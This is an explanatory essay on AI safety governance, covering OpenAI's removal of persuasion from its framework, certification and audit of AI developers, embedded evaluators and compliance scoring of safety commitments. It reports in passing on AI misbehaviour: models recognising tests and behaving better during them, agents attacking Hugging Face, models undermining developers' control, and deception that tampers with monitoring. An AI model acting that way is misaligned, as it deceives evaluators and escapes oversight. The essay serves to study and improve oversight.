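OpenAI's first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023, tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. The second version, in April 2025, introduced five criteria for tracking a risk:

- **Plausible**: there is a causal path from the model's ability to severe harm.
- **Measurable**: tests can track the ability closely.
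- **Severe**: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- **Net new**: nobody could achieve the same result with the tools available in 2021, at the same scale or cost.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable**: people feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible can repair it.

OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not fit these criteria and that many of the problems with persuasion needed society-wide solutions. It did not specify which criteria persuasion failed. Severity is the most likely, since a manipulated election could do great damage without killing anyone or costing a measurable sum. Measurability is another possibility. "Net new" is more debatable, because propaganda has a long history but only recently could a machine argue individually with millions of people.

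OpenAI now addresses persuasion outside its Preparedness Framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists rules for how models should behave, a ban on using OpenAI's products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Under the old framework, OpenAI assessed persuasion before release and could not release a model that it rated above "medium" after safeguards. It had already rated o1 "medium" in 2024. The change therefore removed a test that might soon have delayed a release, although there is no evidence that this was the motive.

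OpenAI also stopped tracking nuclear and radiological risks, because it could not fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting, but it kept them as a "research category" for further work. Persuasion did not get that status. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi objected to this in particular, because covering persuasion had been a strength of the first version that other companies' frameworks lacked.

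Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected further reactions to the change in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called it a mistake at a time when language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a researcher at several policy institutes, argued that it ignored context, because children or people under authoritarian governments may be much easier to harm. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology worried about companies giving up on a risk just as their models approached it.

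A safety researcher from outside OpenAI, speaking anonymously because his employer had not authorised him to comment, defended the decision to stop tracking persuasion. He thought it reasonable to handle disinformation through terms of service, because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and less clear-cut than help with a biological weapon. His view has some merit, since a high score on a persuasion test may reflect a useful ability. Goldman and Kahn mention research in which conversations with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories. However, OpenAI still tracks cybersecurity skills, which are also useful for defence.

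OpenAI published the criteria and the removal in the same document, so an outsider can't tell whether it applied neutral criteria or wrote them to fit a decision it had already made. It also needed no outside approval. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides, with a board committee overseeing the process.

But the removal did not last in practice, because OpenAI signed the EU's code a few months later and thereby agreed to assess its most capable models for harmful manipulation. The code's chairs had looked for risks that somebody had already shown how to assess. OpenAI's earlier work on persuasion was an obvious example, though there is no evidence that the chairs relied on it. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, two months after the final code was published.

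### Norm life cycles and policy windows

Two theories from political science give different accounts of how a new requirement enters a code. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink divide the life of a norm into three stages. During emergence, committed people or groups, called norm entrepreneurs, try to persuade others that a practice is right. If enough important actors accept it, a cascade follows, in which the rest join largely to protect their reputation. For norms among states, Finnemore and Sikkink put this tipping point at roughly a third of all states, and many norms never reach it. During internalisation, professionals come to take the norm for granted and hardly discuss it.

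John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) examines how subjects reach the US government's agenda. It describes three streams that develop mostly independently: problems that people notice, solutions that specialists have prepared, and politics, including elections and the public mood. A policy window opens when the streams come together, and someone with a solution ready has to use it before it closes. A disaster, a new administration, or a law due for renewal can open a window.

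Frontier safety frameworks fit the norm life cycle fairly well. METR and Anthropic acted as norm entrepreneurs, and the rapid spread of frameworks in 2025 looks like a norm cascade, although the Paris summit deadline could also explain that spread. Companies have not yet fully internalised the frameworks, since they still argue over what belongs in them and some drop major promises.

The theory could also explain why OpenAI removed persuasion. If Zvi was right that other companies' frameworks didn't cover it, persuasion had never got past the emergence stage, and OpenAI faced little pressure from its peers to keep it. Dropping biological weapons from its framework would probably have caused much more trouble, because Anthropic and Google DeepMind also cover them. Kingdon's theory suggests a political explanation. OpenAI made the change three months after President Trump took office and signed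 an order condemning government work against disinformation as censorship. That made the subject less welcome in Washington, although again only the timing connects this to OpenAI's decision.

Finnemore and Sikkink's theory predicts that a requirement for a risk that has not yet caused an incident will spread slowly through persuasion and imitation, then rapidly once the leading developers accept it. Kingdon's theory predicts that the requirement will wait a long time, then enter a code suddenly when a policy window opens for some other reason. The history of loss of control fits Kingdon's theory better. Specialists had written about the danger for years. It entered the EU's code within weeks of the start of drafting because the AI Act had set a deadline and experts who took the risk seriously were in charge of the text. Still, those experts first had to be persuaded, and Kingdon's theory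 explains less about how that happened.

### Do codes learn only from disasters?

Safety regulators often claim that rules are written in blood, and Responsible Care and INPO, which both followed accidents, seem to support this. If requirements were added to codes only after disasters, none could be in place before the harm it addresses. That would be a serious problem for risks that might kill millions of people the first time they occur.

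An incident was neither necessary nor sufficient to put a risk on the European code's compulsory list. Loss of control was in the first draft, in November 2024, and stayed, though no AI model was then known to have escaped its developer's control and caused serious harm. Discrimination lost its place on the list even though discrimination by automated systems had already done great damage. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, partly on the basis of an algorithm that used nationality as a risk factor, and the government resigned in 2021. The chairs may have had good reasons for removing discrimination, since the Dutch system was not a general-purpose model and the AI Act's high-risk rules deal with such uses.

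Some participants thought the Code should have been based more on past harm. In its comments, *EU AI Act*, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, warned that the first draft's list of risks would draw resources away from risks with more recent evidence. It made a similar complaint about the third draft, where it considered cyberattacks by far the most concrete of the four compulsory risks. OpenAI, by contrast, accepts in its framework that a company may need significant safeguards against "harms that have never been realized".

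It is more convincing to claim only that incidents speed up the adoption of an item and make it more specific, as the accord's clause on access to outside systems probably shows. Kingdon himself found that a crisis rarely puts a subject on the agenda by itself. It usually reinforces a concern that people already have, or follows other crises of the same kind. People also overestimate the role of disasters because when a rule prevents an accident, there is no accident for them to remember.

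Genetic engineering is the best-known example of safety rules written before any accident had happened. In 1974, leading biologists called for a pause in certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They met at Asilomar in California the next year to discuss safeguards, and the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976. The agency relaxed the guidelines in stages from 1978, as experiments and experience suggested that the dangers were smaller than scientists had feared.

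Those restrictions were removed because of evidence about the risk itself. When OpenAI removed persuasion, it published a definition of severe harm that persuasion did not meet, but no finding that its models had become less persuasive or that its other safeguards were working. A code could require that kind of evidence before anyone deletes an item, and could make the company keep testing until an outside reviewer had seen the evidence.

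## What certification and audit can prove

Outside reviewers can be careless, unqualified or too friendly with the company they review, so somebody has to check them as well. An international system does this for management system standards such as ISO/IEC 42001. It has five links:

1. **The standard.** ISO and IEC publish the requirements but certify nobody.
2. **The company.** It sets up its management system, decides which activities the system covers, and hires a certifier.
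3. **The certifier.** Its auditors read the company's documents, then interview staff and check a sample of records to see whether the company follows its own procedures. The company has to correct any serious failure before it gets a certificate. Certificates normally last three years, with a shorter audit every year.
4. **The accreditation body.** It checks that the certifier is competent and impartial, partly by watching its auditors at work. Each EU country has a single national accreditation body, while several compete in the United States.
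5. **Mutual recognition.** Accreditation bodies in different countries inspect one another and accept one another's decisions, so a buyer in Japan can rely on an American certifier. The International Accreditation Forum built the main arrangement.

An accreditation body doesn't repeat a certifier's audits, and the certifier sees only a sample of the company's records, so a fraud can get past both. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse made breast implants from cheap industrial silicone for years while the German firm TÜV Rheinland, its notified body, approved its quality system. TÜV Rheinland visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and never examined the company's business records or had the implants tested. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine business records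 or test devices, but had to act on evidence that a device might break the rules. An AI developer that showed its certifier good records for one model and didn't mention another would be at least as hard to catch.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds

The general standard for certifiers, ISO/IEC 17021-1, requires competent auditors but doesn't specify what an auditor of an AI company has to know. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for certifiers of AI management systems, mainly on what auditors must know about AI and how long an audit should take.

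According to City AM's *British body tames AI audit frontier with world's first global standard*, hundreds of British firms offer AI assurance, and AI developers provide many of the services. The British Standards Institution warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers. The institution sells certification itself, so it gains if customers avoid cheaper rivals. Its concern is still reasonable, because a buyer can't tell from a certificate whether the auditor spent two weeks on the job or an afternoon.

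ISO/IEC 42006 should make certificates more comparable, but it doesn't make ISO/IEC 42001 stricter, because even better-trained auditors have to work with the risk criteria that the company chose.

### Reading a certificate

Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, announced its first ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in November 2024. The details determine what it is worth to a particular buyer:

| Item | Amazon's certificate | What a buyer should check |
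|---|---|---|
| Scope | The management system for four services: Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe | Whether the service they want is on the list |
| Sites | The announcement named none, but a certificate has to identify them | Whether the teams that build and run the service work there |
| Exclusions | Amazon's other AI services, such as its image recognition service, Rekognition | Which of the standard's 38 controls the company left out, and why |
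| Period | Three years on the normal cycle, so until about November 2027 | Whether the certificate is still valid and when the last yearly audit took place |
| Certifier | Schellman, accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board | Whether the accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001 |

Controls that a company leaves out appear in a separate document, the statement of applicability, which buyers usually have to request.

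Bedrock gives customers access to models from several developers, including Anthropic's Claude. Amazon's certificate covers how Amazon manages that service, so it is not evidence of how Anthropic trained Claude. Anthropic announced its own certificate, also from Schellman, in January 2025. Both companies obtained their certificates before ISO/IEC 42006 was final.

A buyer can infer from a management system certificate that an accredited outside auditor found a working system within the stated scope. This means that someone is responsible for AI risks within that scope, the company records its decisions, and it could lose the certificate if it stopped doing so. The certificate does not show that a particular model passed a safety test or that the company accepts only small risks.

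If Anthropic's certificate followed the normal certification cycle, it was still valid when Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in most of its simulated attacks on a corporate network. A buyer worried about cyberattacks would have learned far more from that test than from the certificate, though the two don't contradict each other.

### Testing a model, auditing controls and auditing claims

Suppose a developer claims that its filter blocks at least 99% of requests for help with cyberattacks, and that it checks this before every model release. An outsider could examine the model, the company's controls or the claim itself.

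A tester might send the model 300 harmful requests and find that the filter blocks them all. If the filter really missed a share *p* of such requests, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent attempts would be

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, this is about 5%, so the tester can be roughly 95% confident that the filter misses less than 1% of requests like these. If criminals send a million such requests, a 1% failure rate still lets 10,000 through. They will also look for requests unlike the ones in the test.

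An auditor of controls would look at whether staff ran the test before each release, who could overrule a bad result, and whether anyone had done so. The auditor might find an excellent procedure built around a poor test. ISO/IEC 42001 certification mostly involves this kind of audit.

An auditor of claims checks whether a developer's statement is true as worded. The word "never" makes this demanding, because the auditor needs a complete list of the company's models, including any used only internally. The auditor also needs test results to check the 99% figure and release records to check the procedure. A developer can make the audit easier by claiming less, so the audit is useful only if the claims matter.

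### A proposal for frontier AI auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors verify developers' safety and security claims and judge their systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would need extensive access to confidential information. Their audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

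The proposal's central argument is that auditors should examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one part can give a false impression of the rest. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this can happen:

- The public model is safe, but the company uses a riskier one internally.
- The company changes a filter or gives the model a new tool after the audit.
- Parts that are safe separately become dangerous together. A model may refuse a harmful request in a chat but help with it as part of an agent that carries out many small steps.
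- The public product is secure but the model's weights are not, and a thief could run the stolen model without its safeguards.

They propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which express how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion:

| Level | Time and access | What the audit could detect | What it could not rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; can query several versions of one system, with its reasoning and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documentation | Abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
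| 2, moderate | Months; partial access to the inner workings of key systems, plus samples of training logs, computing records, safety documents and staff interviews | Negligence; selective use of favourable test results; gaps between policy and practice | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to models and training data, and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
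| 4, very high | Continuous; adds hardware checks, inspections at short notice and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

A company can have a high level of assurance and still be unsafe, because an auditor could be nearly certain that its safeguards are terrible. At the first level, auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it, and some other professions wouldn't call this an audit. The fourth level borrows from arms control, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that it may eventually be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

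They recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered the first achievable in January 2026 and expected the second to be achievable by the middle of that year. The third might be possible in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, if investment began soon. They estimate that a first-level audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, the second level $1 million or more, and the third or fourth several million dollars a year, though they call these estimates very uncertain.

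Many of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that might do the auditing, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which is a reason for caution about how much auditing they recommend. Their affiliations don't affect the proposal's list of what each kind of access leaves unproven, which is more useful. The proposal also depends on meaningful standards to audit against, and the INCITS standard for frontier AI is still unfinished.

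### When the company pays its auditor

Even an auditor with good access may not report everything it finds. The argument that auditors go easy on their clients has five premises:

1. The company chooses its auditor.
2. The company pays the auditor.
3. The auditor wants more work from the company.
4. The company is less likely to rehire an auditor that reports bad news.
5. Outsiders can't easily tell a lenient audit from a rigorous one.

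An auditor in this position earns more by softening its findings, which it can do without lying. It can choose an easier test, describe a serious fault as minor, or give the company time to fix the fault before the report comes out.

The first two premises hold for ordinary ISO certification and for the auditors that companies are to hire under the White House accord. The third depends on how many potential clients an auditor has. An auditor with a thousand clients can afford to lose one, but only a handful of companies train frontier models. The fourth isn't always true, because companies often hire security testers to find faults, and a tough auditor's approval is more convincing to customers.

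The fifth premise matters most, since a lenient auditor would have little to sell if customers could recognise its leniency. Accountants have long relied on this argument. Yet Arthur Andersen, one of the world's most respected accounting firms, earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. Fear of losing its reputation was not enough to keep the firm honest. It approved Enron accounts that turned out to be badly misleading, and the loss of its reputation destroyed it in 2002.

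### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on these incentives comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Plants with high pollution potential had to hire and pay a private auditor, who measured their emissions and sent a report to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

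The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half, chosen at random, entered a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers returned to some of the plants and repeated the auditor's measurements.
- In the second year, auditors received more money if their readings were accurate.

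The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Those auditors reported that only 7% of the plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the reported readings were just below the legal limit, which suggests that the auditors had invented or adjusted them.

The new system made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't simply come from using more honest people. The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

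Because the researchers chose at random which plants would use the new system, it almost certainly caused these changes. But they introduced its parts as a package, so the experiment can't establish, for example, how much assigning auditors at random would achieve without the repeat measurements.

The finding about auditors probably transfers to AI better than the finding about pollution. An AI evaluator faces similar temptations if it depends on the developer for future work. A central fund would be fairly easy to copy, with developers paying in according to their size and somebody else choosing the auditor. Random assignment would be harder because only a few organisations can test a model for, say, biological risks, and their staff may need security clearance. But even a random choice between two or three qualified evaluators would weaken the developer's control.

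Measurement is the bigger obstacle. In Gujarat, an engineer could put a probe in a chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. A second team could repeat an AI test in much the same way if it had the same model version and settings, but it couldn't expect to reach the same answer when judging whether safeguards are "appropriate".

The regulator in Gujarat could also close plants for extreme violations. An honest report on an AI company may only embarrass it unless the company has broken a law, so more truthful audits would not necessarily make AI companies behave more safely.

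### What evaluators could do in 2026

Dozens of organisations around the world evaluate AI models, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. They often have little time. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed to examine OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in five working days before its release and got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

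More time would not solve every problem. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, said it is very hard to know whether a test's results apply in other settings. Models may also recognise a test and behave better during it. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has warned that evaluators are losing the ability to study models that believe nobody is watching. But Mallen also thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat on tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal, so evaluations can also support reassuring conclusions.

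The investigation of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents ran into similar limits. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". The investigators still revealed how large the incident was, which OpenAI's own disclosures had not made clear to the public.

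### Embedded evaluators and their funding

In September 2026, Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Embedded evaluators could watch a model develop during training and question the people who build it, instead of testing a nearly finished product for a few days.

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first partner. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Their combined investment would be at least $400 million a year, about a hundred times what Brundage and colleagues expected a very thorough audit of one company to cost. Much of the money will presumably go on hiring, training and research, but cost is evidently not what prevents deeper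 audits at Anthropic.

The arrangement satisfies the first two premises of the conflict-of-interest argument, because Anthropic selected Accenture and pays it directly. Accenture also has a separate business promoting Anthropic's products to companies. More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter on the day of the announcement about what makes an evaluator "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* lists their minimum conditions:

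- No frontier AI company owns or governs the evaluator.
- The evaluator has no other significant business with such companies.
- No payment or reward depends on what it finds.

Accenture appears to fail the second condition. Anthropic accepts that funding should eventually come from a shared pool or from governments, and says it pays directly for now because the work is urgent.

METR, which was in talks to join the programme at its own expense, takes no money from AI companies or their executives. It has disclosed that AI companies give it free use of their models, that it shares an office building with some of their staff, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with company employees. The former White House adviser David Sacks has questioned its independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. Such connections are hard to avoid in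 a small field where most people who understand frontier models have worked with one another.

Even an evaluator that the company doesn't pay depends on it for access, which it can refuse next time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Paying evaluators from a pooled fund would therefore remove only part of the conflict of interest. Evaluators would also need a right of access that the company couldn't withdraw.

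### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

| Assessor | Subject |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
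| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training |

Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), while Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December. Transluce takes no payment and controls what its report says, but OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, decides on requests for further access and can ask for redactions, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings.

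This last restriction could hide the most important results, because a company's most capable and least tested models are often the ones it hasn't released. But Transluce can disclose which requests OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions, and Apollo has a similar right. Readers will at least know where the gaps are, which they can't learn from most system cards.

Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi compares it to contract work and points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Apollo's assessment comes close to Brundage and colleagues' second level of assurance in its length and access, but it covers one kind of risk, not the whole company. Transluce's assessment is closer to the first level.

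None of these arrangements provides the access that Altman promised, and Transluce says its own access is not "employee-like". Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Apollo's assessors have to inform OpenAI before any substantial conversation with an employee OpenAI hasn't approved. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

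### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October, before the agreements were final, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

The researchers say OpenAI punished them for putting safety first. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. He said talking to METR was his job, and he believed the real reason was his repeated warning that the company was losing its ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied leaking intellectual property, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). The researchers' letter to OpenAI's oversight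 bodies says he removed sensitive details before sharing material, according to The Insider's *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ за «нарушение доверия»*.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement on 9 October, quoted by Financial Express in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it said the breach went beyond what their letter described and had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It declined to give details because it normally keeps employment matters private.

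The public evidence doesn't settle the dispute. OpenAI has not said what the researchers shared, and the researchers can't prove OpenAI's motive. All three had criticised the company's direction or warned about AI publicly, which fits their account, but employees who speak out can also break confidentiality rules. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to withdraw from METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November, but acknowledged that its scope was narrower than METR had proposed.

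The dismissals could make embedded evaluation less effective whichever account is true. Assessors rely on employees to tell them where to look, and an employee who has seen three colleagues lose their jobs after working with outsiders may say less. Apollo's terms also limit embedded evaluation, because Apollo can't publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. A written agreement on what employees may share with each assessor would make it easier to determine whether an accusation of leaking is true.

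## Whether AI developers keep to what they sign

None of the outside assessors working at OpenAI will check whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. Researchers have tried to find out from public documents whether AI developers keep their promises, and since 2026 officials in California and the EU have been able to demand evidence. It helps to separate four things that people often run together:

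- **Signing.** A company publicly agrees to a pledge or code, as Mistral did in Seoul.
- **Publishing a policy.** The company writes down how it will carry out the promise, which Mistral still had not done at the end of 2025.
- **Doing what the policy says.** This is compliance. According to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, xAI committed in its framework to sharing test results but released its Grok 4 model without a system card.
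- **Lowering risk.** A company can follow its policy exactly and still prevent no harm, for instance if its threshold is so high that a dangerous model never reaches it.

A company's statements about a pledge are also a poor guide to how well it has kept it. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked sixteen companies whether they would stick to the safety commitments they had made to the Biden White House (*Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*). Inflection AI and Scale AI said they would, while Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the same companies on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. Anthropic scored 80%, Microsoft 73%, and Inflection AI and Scale AI 37% each.

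### Decoupling

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained why an organisation's daily practice can differ from its formal policy. Organisations adopt policies partly because regulators, customers and peers expect them to, and because doing so earns them trust and money. If a policy gets in the way of the work, managers tend to separate the two, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Managers do this by leaving goals vague, avoiding close inspection and assuming that everyone is acting in good faith.

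This can happen without anyone lying. A developer's safety team may believe in its framework while engineers with a launch date rarely look at it. Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell (2012) later described a second kind of decoupling, in which staff follow a policy carefully but the policy does little to achieve its purpose. For example, an AI company might run every test in its framework, but the tests might miss the real danger.

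To detect the first kind, an outsider needs evidence of what people at the company do from day to day. Most studies of AI developers have had access only to documents.

### Scoring the White House commitments

Seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, and nine more had joined by July 2024. They promised, among other things, to red-team their models, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, and publish what their models can and can't do.

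Wang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company got a point if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. Scores ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI, with an average of 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74% against 41% for the other ten. The Forum's members include the largest developers, which already published a lot about their models, so the gap doesn't prove that joining improves compliance.

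Vague commitments were hard to score. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs and at first disagreed on about a quarter. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The average score for marking AI-generated content was high, at 92%, partly because companies that made no audio or visual models got those points automatically.

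The companies scored lowest on security of model weights. Wang and colleagues looked for cybersecurity practices, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which employees can access the weights. Eleven of the sixteen companies got no points, and no company got all three. The paper's abstract gives the average as 17%, but its results section gives 22.9%. The lower figure must be right, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft got two points each, and Amazon and Google can only have got one each, which makes 8 points out of a possible 48.

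These scores measure what the companies disclosed, not what they did. Apart from their commitment to public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish evidence of their conduct. The item on weights was also a poor fit for some of them, because Meta was giving away the weights of its best models at the time and Palantir mostly used models that others had developed.

### Grading frameworks and companies

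Stelling and colleagues, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, assessed what companies promise. They scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary framework that combined the best provision any company had adopted on each criterion:

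| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Scores on some criteria were low for every company. Nine frameworks scored zero on looking for previously unknown risks, and the others scored at most 10%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The highest score for safeguards against loss of control was OpenAI's 30%.

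Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, so they couldn't tell whether companies followed them. A company that ignored an excellent framework would still score well. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, uses a broader measure, the AI Safety Index, last updated in July 2026. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, seven experts graded nine companies in six categories, using public data and the companies' survey answers. 민 (2026) reported in *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* that Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

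The index covers some conduct as well as documents, such as Anthropic's work with the military, but its experts had no power to inspect anything. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't answer the survey, so the experts knew less about them. Mistral objected that the index doesn't suit its approach of releasing models that anyone can download and modify.

The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had recently weakened or dropped promises to stop development at a certain level of risk. Because a company can't break a promise it has withdrawn, developers' compliance records could improve while their safeguards got worse.

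### Do low scores prove bad faith?

Companies that meant what they signed could still get low scores like these, for at least three reasons.

One possible explanation for a low score is secrecy. A company that protects its weights very well has good reason not to describe how, and Wang and colleagues would have given it a zero. But secrecy only partly excuses a low score, because for each of the three indicators on weights, at least one company published enough to meet it. A developer can confirm that it has a programme to detect insider threats without explaining how to evade it.

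Scores also depend on the rater's choice of benchmark. Stelling and colleagues call their criteria "aspirational", and no company had promised to meet them, so a score of 18% does not show that a company broke a promise. Different criteria can also change the rankings. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20% in their study, but AI Lab Watch, another rating project, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

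The third explanation is immature science, and the peer ceilings help show where it applies. Even the best provisions on risk analysis add up to only 39%, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to do it well. The ceiling for governance is 75%, and banks and nuclear operators have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades. Yet seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit. Immature science can't explain those zeros, although some of these companies may have auditors their frameworks don't mention.

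Proving bad faith requires showing that a company knew it wasn't doing what it claimed. The history of xAI's framework is suspicious but doesn't prove this. A draft from February 2025 included specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and the final framework in August left the thresholds out. But xAI had never adopted the draft as its final policy, and it may have had technical reasons for the change. Its internal records might settle the question, but only an authority with legal powers could compel xAI to release them.

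### Alleged breaches of SB 53

The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, has accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by not following its own frameworks. Its first allegation concerned a model released in February 2026. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI said it was treating the model as "High" for cyber risk because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that threshold. The Midas Project argued that this rating also required safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour. OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods.

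The second allegation, in September, depended on which of OpenAI's documents applied. In May the company had published a Frontier Governance Framework for regulators, in addition to its older Preparedness Framework. According to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, the new document calls for every new model to be given a risk level from one to three in each of four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Midas Project found no such levels in the system cards for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

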